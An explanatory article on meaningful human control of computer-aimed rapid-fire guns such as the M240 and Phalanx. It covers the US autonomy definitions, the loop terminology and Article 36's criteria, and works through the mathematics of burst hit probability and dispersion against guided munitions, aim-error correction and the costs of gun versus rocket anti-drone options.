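# Meaningful human control of rapid-fire guns on autonomous weapons

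## What is a rapid-fire autonomous gun, and what does meaningful human control ask of it?

A rapid-fire autonomous gun is a machine gun or rotary cannon that a computer aims and that, in at least one mode, can pick a target and open fire without waiting for a person's approval. It fires roughly fourteen to seventy-five bullets or shells a second that can't be steered once fired, whereas a missile usually carries one warhead to one target and steers on the way. Meaningful human control means that people keep a real, informed say over the use of force, whatever the weapon. The term is popular, but people disagree about exactly what it requires.

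Rapid-fire autonomous guns range from the M240 to Phalanx. The M240 is an ordinary belt-fed 7.62-millimetre infantry machine gun that fires about fourteen rounds a second. Engineers have put it on motorised mounts so that a computer can aim it. Phalanx is a radar-directed 20-millimetre rotary cannon that fires up to seventy-five rounds a second. Warships carry it as a last defence against incoming missiles.

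### Automatic fire and unguided rounds

An automatic weapon is a gun that keeps loading and firing for as long as the trigger is held or an electrical firing signal stays on. In the M240, gas from the burning powder drives the bolt back, ejecting the empty case and bringing up the next round. In Phalanx, an external drive spins six barrels, and each fires as it comes round. The word "automatic" describes this cycle, not who chooses the target, so it applies even when a soldier picks every target by eye. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to be automatic and might fire only one missile an hour.

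The rate of fire, or cyclic rate, is the number of rounds a gun releases per minute while firing continuously. It is about 840 for the M240 and 4,500 for Phalanx at its fastest setting. The rate excludes pauses for cooling and reloading, so no gun sustains it for long. A burst is the run of rounds released by one firing command, whether a person or software gives it. In half a second, the M240 fires seven rounds and Phalanx fires about thirty-seven. Most of the difficulty with human control arises because one command to an automatic gun usually releases many rounds, whereas one command to a missile launcher usually releases a single missile.

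The barrel sets the direction of an unguided round. Gravity, air resistance and wind then act on the round, and neither the gun nor a person can correct its path. A guided munition can keep correcting its path until it arrives, typically using a sensor, a small computer and movable fins. A gun can shift its barrel between rounds to change where later bullets go, but it can't redirect bullets already in the air.

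### Which steps a machine can take over

Firing at a target is the last of five steps, after detection, identification, tracking and aiming. Detection means noticing an object on a radar screen or in a camera image. Identification means working out whether it is a drone or a bird, and whose drone it is. Tracking means following it and estimating its speed and course. Aiming at a moving target means calculating where it will be when the round arrives and pointing the barrel there. A gunner with a plain M240 does all of this by eye and hand, and relies heavily on practised guesswork.

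A machine can take over any of these steps, and it can take over most of them without the weapon counting as autonomous. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which individual targets, or which specific group of targets, it engages. The machine can still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones and decide when to fire. A specific group could be one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class such as "enemy tanks" is too broad to qualify.

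The same directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting here means only identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. If a soldier marks a drone on a screen and the computer then tracks it, swings the barrel and chooses when to fire, the gun is semi-autonomous. If the computer also marks the drone, the gun is autonomous, though the hardware may be identical. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, accordingly describes the American categories as based on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology.

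A remotely controlled gun differs from an autonomous one because its operator, who may be in the next vehicle, actively controls it through a camera and a communications link. Moving the gunner away from the gun does not hand any decision to a machine. A gun can also choose targets itself with people close by, as Phalanx can in one of its modes on the deck of a crewed ship.

The directive excludes "unguided munitions" from its scope. The natural reading is that this excludes the bullet but not the computer-aimed gun that fires it, though a reader could mistakenly take it to exclude both. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) counts the launching platform, the sensor and the targeting process as parts of a weapon system along with the munition, and in a computer-aimed gun those other parts select the target.

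The American definition is the most widely quoted, but there is no agreed international definition, and terms remain unsettled even in Washington. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive. That deadline fell in early September, and the revision may replace the 2023 wording.

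### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public argument uses different terms, based on the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the weapon fires unless that person stops it. With nobody in or on the loop, people set the mission and switch the weapon on, then have no further say in what it attacks.

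Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, use a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the next, a program suggests several targets and the human chooses among them. The other three levels match the loop terms: the program selects a target and a human must approve it, the program selects and engages while a human holds a veto, and the program does everything based on the mission it received at activation. The scale separates choosing among several targets from approving a single one, which "in the loop" groups together. Choosing takes more work, and probably more thought, than approving.

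The veto arrangement is already common. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft. Such attacks may leave a human too little time to respond. People set the rules of engagement for these systems, decide when to activate them and supervise them while they run, but do not approve each target.

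The "loop" terms and the Department of Defense's categories conflict on one point. A gun with a supervisor who can stop it is "on the loop", yet the Department classes it as autonomous, in a sub-category it calls operator-supervised. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the American definition of autonomy as "human out of the loop". The same gun can therefore be described as supervised in one article and fully autonomous in another, and both descriptions follow accepted usage. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist in American policy. The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

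For an automatic gun, the loop terms also don't specify how much firing one approval covers. "In the loop" means that a person approves before the weapon fires, but that approval could cover a single round, a burst, or every burst until the target falls or escapes. Under the strictest version, per-shot authorisation, a person approves each round before the gun fires it.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

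Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaigning organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The paper criticised the UK government. A minister had told the House of Lords in March 2013 that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was only a small technical step, and could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 thought that promising "human control" was not enough, because some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission and almost any machine would therefore meet the standard.

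The paper therefore lists three minimum requirements for control over an individual attack. First, the operator and the planners should know enough about the target area, why a given object has come up as a target, the mission's purpose, and the effects the weapon will have in that setting. Second, a human operator should start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the outcome. The second requirement appears to be met by one action per attack, not one per round, and the organisation accepts that a single attack may include several target objects.

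Guns have been part of this debate from the start. Article 36's examples of weapons already in service that attack automatically on sensor cues are ship-mounted anti-missile systems, with a footnote citing Phalanx, and certain munitions with sensor fuzes. According to the paper, the usual defence of such weapons is that the operator understands how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they run. Article 36 objected that British doctrine set no limits on either.

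Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016) reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates at the UN talks in Geneva. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a fire button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

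Roff and Moyes then list conditions that overlap heavily with the 2013 ones. They ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, for accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the setting, for timely human action with a chance to intervene, and for accountability. They allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that another system or process may intervene instead of a person when a system acts faster than humans can react. That concession matters a good deal for a gun with about 71 milliseconds between rounds, and even more for one with 13.

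### The light and the button

The second premise has a standard illustration, which Horowitz and Scharre credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room with a light bulb and a button, and has been told to press the button every time the light goes on. Each press fires a weapon somewhere. The person fires every shot but doesn't know what the target is, or whether there is one, so hardly anyone would say that they control the weapon. If the bulb were wired straight to the trigger, the weapon would fire the same shots at nearly the same moments without them.

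So a human action for every shot is not enough for meaningful control. Article 36 (2015) made the same point to the British government, saying that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. The example does not depend on speed, because the person would be no better placed to refuse if the light came on only once a day.

An operator can rely on a machine for information and still be in control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this engagement is lawful. Based on such cases, they propose that operators should make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to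 ensure that their actions are lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has had such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a projectile by nature cannot be called back. The point about calling back seems right for a single bullet but only partly right for a burst, because an order to stop can still prevent the remaining rounds from being fired. If bullets take one second to reach the target, Phalanx at full rate has seventy-five in the air when the order is given, and only those are too late to stop.

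People also disagree about whether meaningful human control is a guide to designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the existing laws of war, or an additional rule that could make a weapon illegal even if its use broke no other. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed early on that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the end of Article 36's phrase, which left unclear whether they meant control of the weapon, of its critical functions or of each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the requirement, called it "little more than an empty box" as it stood in 2019.

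### Two separate questions

Control of a rapid-fire autonomous gun involves two questions. The first is where the rounds go, which depends on the barrel, the ammunition, the range and how well the computer points the gun. The second is who decides to fire, and on what information. A person could conscientiously approve a burst that then sprays across a street, and closer supervision would not fix that. A computer could also put every round into a drone that nobody chose to shoot down, a problem that better aim would not solve. The two questions overlap in Article 36's information requirement, because an operator who does not know how widely a burst will scatter does not know the weapon's effects.

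## Where do unguided bursts land, compared with guided munitions?

Most of the rounds in an unguided burst miss a small target, even when the burst succeeds. They land in a patch around where the barrel was actually pointing, and the patch widens with distance. A guided munition that works properly usually lands within a metre or two of the point its operator marked, at almost any range within its reach. One that fails can land well away from that point, and guided munitions generally carry much more explosive than gun rounds.

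### Aim error and dispersion

An unguided round misses because of aim error, dispersion or both. Aim error is the distance between the intended point and the centre of the burst, and every round in the burst shares it. For example, a rifle with a bent sight can put ten bullets through one small hole a metre to the left of the target. Dispersion is the random scatter of individual rounds around the centre of the burst. A gun with a worn barrel scatters its rounds widely even when it is aimed perfectly.

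Dispersion comes from small differences between shots. The US Army study *Multiple Round Hit Probabilities Associated with Combat Vehicle Fire Control Gun Systems* (Cerrato and Pfleger, 1974) lists the size and number of the powder grains, the fit of the projectile in its case and the way the round sits in the chamber. These differ for every round, so no sight or computer can correct for them in advance.

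Aim error has more causes. Some, such as the gap between the sight and the barrel, are constant at a given range, and a decent, well-maintained system corrects for all of them. Wind, air temperature and the tilt of the vehicle change slowly, so they shift every burst in an engagement the same way. The gunner's error in laying the sight on the target changes with each burst but is the same for all the rounds in it.

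Both kinds of miss grow with range because both are errors in angle. The usual unit is the milliradian, the angle that spans one metre at a distance of 1,000 metres. Rounds that scatter by half a metre at 500 metres scatter by a metre at 1,000. *Missing Targets*, an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, recommends stating scatter as an angle because the same number then applies at any distance.

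Against a moving target, aim error can grow faster than range, because a round slows down in flight and the target has more time to move. One of the 20-millimetre shells that the land version of Phalanx fires takes 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 metres, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns. If the computer's estimate of the target's speed is wrong by one metre per second, the burst arrives 3.7 metres off.

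American fighters carry the M61, a six-barrel cannon, and Phalanx uses a modified version. The maker's data sheet, General Dynamics' *20mm M61A1 M61A2 Gatling Gun* (2025), puts 80% of the M61's rounds inside a circle 8 milliradians across, which is four metres wide at 500 metres and eight metres wide at 1,000.

### The chance that a burst hits

The standard formula treats a round's horizontal and vertical errors as independent, each following the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. The chance that a round lands farther than a distance r from the centre is then exp(−r²/2σ²). So if the gun points exactly at the middle of a disc-shaped target of radius r, the chance that one round hits is

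p = 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²).

*Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002), a tutorial from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives this result. Washburn warns that people also use it where it is at best approximate, for example when errors along the line of fire are much larger than errors across it. People often report accuracy instead as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle that contains half the rounds. Setting p to one half and solving for r gives a CEP of 1.18σ.

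For a burst of n rounds, the chance that every round misses is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a hypothetical gun with a scatter (σ) of 1 milliradian fires with perfect aim at a small drone 500 metres away, whose outline is a disc of 15 centimetres' radius. At that distance σ is 0.5 metres and r²/2σ² is 0.045, so each round has about a 4% chance of hitting. A 20-round burst hits at least once about 59% of the time, so firing it can be a reasonable choice for the gunner, even though on average about 19 of the 20 rounds miss the drone and land elsewhere.

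At 1,000 metres, σ doubles to one metre, so the rounds spread over four times the area. Each round's chance of hitting drops to about 1.1%, and the chance that at least one round in the burst hits is about 20%.

The M61 scatters its rounds more widely than the invented gun. Its 80% circle implies a σ of about 2.2 milliradians, so a 20-round burst would have only about a 17% chance of hitting the same small drone at 500 metres at least once. This is one reason designers of such guns rely on a high rate of fire.

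### When the whole burst is off

The burst formula multiplies each round's chance of missing, which is correct only if the misses are independent. A shared aim error makes them dependent. If the first round went left because the gun was pointing left, the second probably goes left too. The correct method, which Cerrato and Pfleger use, is to calculate the burst's chance of a hit for each possible aim error, then average those chances, weighted by how likely each error is.

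In the invented example, if the centre of the burst is one metre off at 500 metres, the burst's chance of a hit falls from 59% to about 12%. One metre at that range is an error of only 2 milliradians, about a ninth of a degree.

| Range | Scatter (σ) at that range | Shared aim error | One round hits | At least one of 20 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.5 m | none | 4.4% | 59% |
| 1,000 m | 1 m | none | 1.1% | 20% |
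| 500 m | 0.5 m | 1 m | 0.6% | 12% |
| 500 m | 0.7 m | 1 m | 0.8% | 15% |
| 500 m | 0.25 m | 1 m | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The last two rows show that if the aim is off, a gun with a little more scatter does better than a very precise one, which hardly ever hits because all its rounds land close together in the wrong place. Washburn says that when shots share an error, the shooter should usually aim them in a pattern. In an example with four weapons, where the shared error is much larger than the scatter, the best pattern is a square, which kills the target 80% of the time. Aiming all four at the same point would succeed less than half the time. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists "deliberate dispersion of shells to compensate for pointing errors" among the features of the Phalanx gun. So some of the spray from such a gun is intentional,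 and making the gun more precise without also improving its aim could make it less effective.

Firing more rounds helps much less than it would if each round's error were independent. Suppose the aim error varies at random from burst to burst, with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction at 500 metres. If the rounds' errors were independent, 200 rounds would hit at least once about 83% of the time. Because the rounds in a burst share the same aim error, the figure is about 48%. Phalanx can fire 200 rounds in under three seconds, but most of them will miss if the barrel is pointing at the wrong place.

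Cerrato and Pfleger found that when the spread of the aim error is larger than the dispersion of the rounds, the average number of rounds needed for a first hit is infinite if nobody corrects the aim. Most bursts would still hit fairly soon, but occasionally the aim is so far off that even a huge number of rounds would miss, and those cases make the average infinite. In practice, a person or a radar corrects the aim. The radar on Phalanx, for example, tracks the gun's outgoing rounds to do this.

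### How guidance removes error, and how it fails

A guided munition leaves the launcher with some error, then measures and corrects it in flight. With laser guidance, somebody on the ground or in an aircraft keeps a laser spot on the target, and sensors on the munition detect the reflected light. If the spot is to the left of where the munition is heading, the munition turns left. It repeats this many times a second, so if a gust pushes it sideways halfway along, it detects the new angle to the spot and steers back towards it.

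A guided munition's accuracy depends less on range than an unguided round's because it corrects its course throughout the flight, so the errors that matter are those near the end. A sensor that misreads the direction of the laser spot by 1 milliradian is off by 4 metres when the spot is 4 kilometres away, but by only 10 centimetres at 100 metres. With an unguided round, any angular error at the muzzle applies over the whole distance. Range still has some effect on a guided munition, because the munition loses speed, and therefore the ability to turn, and because a more distant laser makes a larger and shakier spot.

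Other munitions use satellite navigation to steer to coordinates. Nobody has to mark the target during the flight, and cloud does not affect the guidance. But because these munitions fly to a fixed location, they miss a target that has since moved.

Guidance fails in several ways. Cloud, smoke or dust can hide the laser spot, or the operator can let it drift off the target. A jammer can drown out the faint satellite signals, and the munition must then rely on internal motion sensors that drift. Russian jamming in Ukraine has made American satellite-guided artillery shells much less effective. A munition can also work correctly but have the wrong coordinates. In May 1999, American satellite-guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, the bombs hit the location they were given, but the planners had mistaken it for that of a Yugoslav arms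 agency.

Guided munitions miss less often than guns, but the size and direction of a bad miss are much harder to predict. A gun's misses mostly cluster near the target, and a commander who knows the gun can predict roughly how wide the cluster will be. Salerno-Garthwaite's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage* describes one safeguard against bad misses, a satellite-guided fuze for artillery shells made by Northrop Grumman. If the shell is going to miss by more than 150 metres, the fuze can switch off the explosive so that the shell lands without exploding.

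### Measured accuracy

The longest record comparing unguided and guided munitions comes from bombing, which is an imperfect comparison for gunfire. In the US Air Force news story *Precision strikes keeping enemy on target*, Kimmons puts the typical miss at around 3,300 feet in the Second World War and 10 feet in recent operations. Small errors were enough to make wartime bombs miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of a B-17 bomber at 23,000 feet, whose bomb fell for 38 seconds. If the crew had the aircraft's speed wrong by two miles per hour and its height wrong by 25 feet, the bomb landed 115 feet from its target.

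The standard 500-pound bomb of that war killed only within 60 to 90 feet. If we treat the 3,300 feet as a CEP, the hit formula gives a single bomb about one chance in 2,000 of landing within 90 feet of its target. With a CEP of 10 feet, it would almost always land that close. Wartime air forces compensated by dropping many bombs, much as a machine gun compensates by firing many rounds.

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, calculated that 60% of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges in the 1991 Gulf War hit them, compared with fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs. The guided bombs were more than eight times as likely to hit, though two in five still missed.

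The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1997 that the campaign did not support manufacturers' claim of "one-target, one-bomb" for laser-guided munitions. Each destroyed target took an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. The GAO also found that sensors advertised for use in bad weather worked less well than the Pentagon had reported, or not at all, in cloud, smoke, dust or high humidity.

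For guns, the clearest measurements come from a test of the A-10, an American attack aircraft with a seven-barrel 30-millimetre cannon, the GAU-8. *Combat Damage Assessment Team A-10/GAU-8 Low Angle Firings Versus Individual Soviet Tanks* (Stolfi, Clemens and McEachin, 1979) describes seven low passes over the Nevada desert against T-62 tanks loaded with ammunition and fuel. The pilots opened fire from roughly 850 to 1,350 metres, in bursts of 120 to 165 rounds. Only 10% of the rounds hit the tanks. One burst missed altogether, and the other six disabled or destroyed five tanks.

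The gun worked well as a weapon, even though some 800 rounds missed a target several metres long and went into the desert. The testers noticed that more of the hits came early in each burst, and recommended firing from closer in, with bursts of 50 to 100 rounds. That would have meant more hits per round and fewer strays. But these pilots were aiming by eye from a fast, low aircraft, so the 10% hit rate reflects a good deal of aim error that a computer could remove.

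King's *A-10 fires its first laser-guided rocket* reports that in February 2013 the same type of aircraft, an A-10, fired two guided rockets at a ground target from 10,000 and 15,000 feet. The weapon, the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS), is an ordinary 70-millimetre rocket with a laser guidance section fitted between the motor and the warhead. The second rocket flew into a 70-knot headwind and still landed within the required two metres, and the project manager saw a rocket hit within inches of the laser spot.

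Two shots are a very small sample, but they fit the maker's own results. BAE Systems' *Test Demonstrates APKWS' Short-Range Accuracy and Penetrator Warhead Performance* reports six shots from helicopters at ranges of 1.5 to 4 kilometres, all of which landed less than a metre from the laser spot. To put even half its rounds within a metre of the target at 4 kilometres, a gun would need no aim error and a scatter of about 0.2 milliradians, roughly a tenth of the M61's. These were arranged tests in which somebody kept the laser on the target throughout, so they indicate what the rocket can do rather than how often it succeeds in war.

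### Gun or laser-guided rocket against drones?

Cheap attack drones have made the choice between unguided bursts and guided munitions a practical one. In April 2024, during Iran's barrage against Israel, the crew of an American F-15E fighter ran out of missiles and tried the aircraft's 20-millimetre cannon on a drone at night. TWZ's *F-15E Pilot Recounts Having To Switch To Guns After Missiles Ran Dry* reports that the burst missed and that the pilot, who could feel the ground getting closer, judged another attempt too risky.

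The Air Force turned to the rocket instead. *Laser-Guided Rockets Now Primary Anti-Drone Weapon For USAF Jets In Middle East* (Trevithick and Altman, 2025) reports that the rocket had shot down "scores" of drones in the region. The anti-aircraft version doesn't need a direct hit, because it has a proximity fuze that sets off the warhead when the rocket passes close enough. During the same Iranian barrage, another crew dropped a laser-guided bomb on a drone and just missed. The bomb had no such fuze, so the near miss had no effect. In November 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *WORLD* (2026) still described the rocket as the main way for American and allied fighters to stop attack drones.

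In December 2026, TWZ editor Rogoway argued in *Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones* that fighters should go back to using guns against drones, with software controlling the attack (Rogoway, 2026). The pilot would choose from a handful of preset attack profiles according to the urgency, the weather and what lies on the ground below. Once the sensors had locked onto the drone, the fighter would fly the run and fire the gun by itself, while the pilot watched and could abort at any time. Rogoway calls this a "man on the loop", but if the pilot has chosen the drone, the system would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

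Cost is the strongest part of the case. Rogoway expects a gun engagement to cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Trevithick and Altman estimate that the rocket's guidance section costs $15,000 to $20,000, and the motor and warhead a few thousand more. Officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Use New Laser-Guided Rockets to Shoot Down Houthi Drones* say only that the rocket costs less than $40,000. Foreign buyers may pay much more. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that in May 2026 the State Department approved the sale of 10,000 guidance kits to Israel for $992.4 million, or about $99,000 each, though such packages often include support and spares. Even that is far less than the price of a short-range Sidewinder missile, which is roughly $450,000.

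The gun also has an advantage in bad weather. Cloud makes it hard for a targeting pod to keep a laser on a drone, and without the laser the rocket has no guidance. A radar can track the drone through cloud and provide the data the computer needs to aim the gun.

The gun and the rockets are closer on ammunition than Rogoway suggests. The built-in gun takes no space under the wings, so its rounds add to whatever else the fighter carries. But a fighter like the F-16 has only about 500 rounds, which the M61 can fire in five seconds. That is enough for about ten attempts at half a second of fire per drone. An F-15E can carry 42 of the rockets along with eight air-to-air missiles, with some fuel penalty.

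The chance of hitting the drone depends on the range. If we treat the drone as a disc half a metre in radius, use the maker's figure for the M61's scatter, and assume no aim error, a 50-round burst would hit at least once more than 99% of the time at 500 metres and about 72% of the time at 1,000 metres. One hit may not be enough to bring the drone down. Rogoway wants the computer to fire from as far away as the gun allows, to keep the fighter clear of the drone's exploding warhead, but the longer range makes a hit less likely. Software can reduce aim error but not the M61's scatter. Rogoway promises "exacting accuracy" but reports no test of it.

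Missed rounds are the main argument against using the gun. In the calculation above, about 45 of the 50 rounds miss at 500 metres and about 49 at 1,000. Rogoway acknowledges that a fighter's shells can fly for many miles and then explode where they land, especially when the fighter shoots from almost directly behind the drone, so the pilot has to consider the ground below when choosing a profile. Over the sea or an empty desert, the gun's low price probably makes it the better choice. Over a town, one rocket with a proximity fuze looks much safer than 50 shells, although a rocket that misses also falls to the ground, as does the drone, possibly with its warhead intact.

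### Shells that self-destruct, burst in the air or steer

Some gun rounds destroy themselves in flight, which narrows the gap between unguided bursts and guided munitions. The naval Phalanx fires solid tungsten darts with an effective range of 1,490 metres and a maximum range of 5,500 metres, according to NavWeaps. A dart that misses can therefore travel another four kilometres, usually over open water. When the US Army put Phalanx on land to shoot down rockets and mortar shells over its bases in Iraq, it switched to explosive rounds that self-destruct, to reduce the risk to civilians and its own troops.

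A self-destructing round typically carries a tracer, a slow-burning charge in its base that sets off the explosive when it burns through. The round breaks up in the air, and most of its fragments are small enough to lose speed quickly. Self-destruction changes the risk on the ground but does not improve the hit rate. It also depends on every tracer working. At a hypothetical failure rate of one round in a hundred, a 300-round engagement would still drop three live shells to the ground.

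Airburst shells improve the hit rate. The gun programs a timer in the shell as it leaves the barrel, and the shell bursts just short of the target and throws a cone of pellets forward. Rheinmetall's 35-millimetre AHEAD shell releases 152 of them. In the hit formula, this is equivalent to a bigger target, because a shell that would have passed a metre wide may now hit. The gun can fire fewer shells for the same effect, so fewer go astray, but anyone in the cone is in more danger than they would be from a single solid round.

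Guided rounds improve a gun's accuracy the most. In 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released footage of a .50-calibre bullet changing course to follow a moving target. The Italian company Leonardo sells a 76-millimetre naval shell that steers itself along a radar beam towards an incoming missile. But each round needs its own sensor and steering, which are hard to fit into a 20-millimetre shell and expensive at 75 rounds a second, so for now guided rounds suit guns that fire slowly.

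### Accuracy and blast

A more accurate weapon does not always harm fewer bystanders. A solid bullet that misses endangers whoever is in its path, but a bomb endangers everyone nearby even when it lands exactly on its target. The wartime 500-pound bomb had a lethal radius of 60 to 90 feet (18 to 27 metres), and air forces still use bombs of that weight with guidance kits. If people are standing 15 metres from the target, a perfectly guided bomb of that size will probably kill them, while a short machine-gun burst at close range might well not.

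Warhead size therefore matters as well as guidance. The A-10 test team expected less collateral damage from a small guided rocket because of both its accuracy and its light warhead. A guided artillery shell limits damage less well. Northrop Grumman's own illustration, which Salerno-Garthwaite repeats, is a shot at the goal line of a football pitch from 20 kilometres away. An ordinary barrage would destroy the pitch and the stands around it, while a shell with the guided fuze would hit the line but still destroy the whole goal area.

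Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex who gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons, adds that precise weapons can lead to attacks that would not otherwise happen, a problem that better engineering cannot solve. A commander with only inaccurate weapons may decide not to attack a target in a town because too many people would die. With a precise weapon, the expected harm is small enough to be lawful, so the attack goes ahead and kills a few bystanders.

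## How far does machine aiming improve an unguided gun?

Machine aiming greatly improves an unguided gun that would otherwise be badly aimed, but adds very little once the gun is aimed correctly. A computer can remove most of the aim error but none of the dispersion, and it can't correct rounds already fired if the target turns. The published tests are consistent with this, but nearly all of them report drones shot down at fairly short range, and very few report how many rounds were fired.

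### From tracking to firing

The computer first has to track the target. A radar or camera measures the target's position many times a second, and each measurement is slightly wrong, so the computer averages the recent ones. A longer average removes more of the noise, but if the target is turning, the older measurements describe a course it has already left. *Supplement to Parametric Study of Advanced Forward Area Air Defense Weapon System* (Weiss, 1974), a study of anti-aircraft guns for the US Army, gives figures for this trade-off. For an aircraft about 2.6 kilometres away, averaging over 1.5 seconds instead of one reduces the typical miss caused by radar noise from 8 metres to 5.5, but increases the miss caused by a gentle, steady turn from 8 metres to 11.

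The gun must also point ahead of a moving target, by a distance called the lead. A 7.62-millimetre bullet takes roughly three-quarters of a second to travel 500 metres, and in that time a drone crossing at 30 metres per second covers more than 20 metres. A computer can calculate the lead from the drone's range and speed, and can allow for gravity, air resistance and wind.

The mount then has to point the barrel in the calculated direction despite recoil, and sometimes from a moving vehicle. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) describes a US Army test of software for this in April 2026. The software combined the vehicle's sensor data with the aiming calculation, and a standard remotely operated gun mount shot down drones while the vehicle was moving. The Army doesn't say how many drones or rounds were involved, but says the software will reduce the number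 of rounds needed per drone once it matures.

Software can't easily compensate for loose parts. The lead engineer of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret, told Kabachynskyi in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* that mechanical slack was one of the biggest problems. By that account, one millimetre of play can shift the point of impact by several dozen metres. A shift that large would require play very close to the pivot or a very distant target. One millimetre of play ten centimetres from the pivot causes an error of 10 milliradians, or 10 metres at a range of 1,000 metres, which is still easily enough to miss a drone.

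Finally, the computer can time the shot. A swinging or shaking barrel points in the right direction only some of the time, and the computer can delay firing until it does.

### The errors that remain

The target can still turn while a round is in the air. A 7.62-millimetre bullet takes about a second and a half to travel 800 metres. If a small drone starts accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared just as the gun fires, it will be more than 5 metres from the predicted point when the bullet gets there. At 200 metres the bullet takes about a quarter of a second, and the drone will be only about 15 centimetres from that point. This alone should make automated guns do much better at close range, where the scatter is also narrower.

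Reducing dispersion takes better barrels and ammunition. A newer version of Phalanx has barrels that are 18 inches longer and much thicker than the originals, with a brace and a muzzle restraint, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024). The company says these changes improve the pattern of the rounds.

Weiss compares the errors using the example of a gun that fires 140 rounds in seven seconds at an aircraft diving towards it, at an average range of 2.7 kilometres.

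| Source of error | Typical miss at 2.7 km | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the radar tracking | 8 m | A better sensor or longer averaging |
| Scatter of rounds and other random errors | 5.4 m | Mainly better barrels, mounts and ammunition |
| Side wind of 5 m/s | 4 m | Measuring the wind, or watching where rounds go |
| Sight and barrel misaligned by 1 milliradian | 2.7 m | Calibration, or watching where rounds go |
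| Target accelerating steadily at 1 m/s² | 8 m | Better prediction, unless the turn starts after firing |

With these errors, the 140 rounds have a 17% chance of destroying the aircraft, if half of all hits are fatal. Removing the wind and alignment errors completely would raise this only to about 20%. But if the sight starts 5 milliradians out of line, perhaps after a drive over rough ground, the chance is about 9%, and removing both errors would more than double it.

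Weiss estimates that correcting the aim based on where the rounds go generally improves a carefully calibrated gun by less than a factor of two, and a gun in realistic combat conditions by more than a factor of four. These figures are half a century old and concern aircraft, so they are a poor guide to how often a modern turret hits a drone at 300 metres. But the distinction still holds between errors a computer can correct and those it can't.

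### Closed-loop spotting in Phalanx

Phalanx makes this kind of correction automatically while it fires. A US Navy training text on the site Navy Advancement calls the method closed-loop spotting and describes it as the gun's main technical achievement. The radar tracks the incoming missile and the outgoing rounds at the same time. When the rounds reach the missile's distance, the system measures how far they miss by, and the computer corrects the aim. For example, if the rounds pass two metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away, the barrel has to move 2 milliradians to the right. The radar then measures the next miss as the gun keeps firing.

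Gunners have long done something similar by watching the glow of tracer rounds. Weiss explains that aircraft became too fast for this, and engagements too short. An observer watching tracer can see when the stream is passing too high, but it is much harder to tell whether the rounds passed ahead of the target or behind it, because that depends on where the target was when they reached its distance. Phalanx's radar measures distance as well as direction, so the system can correct errors in the lead, such as those caused by rounds leaving the barrel more slowly than the computer assumes.

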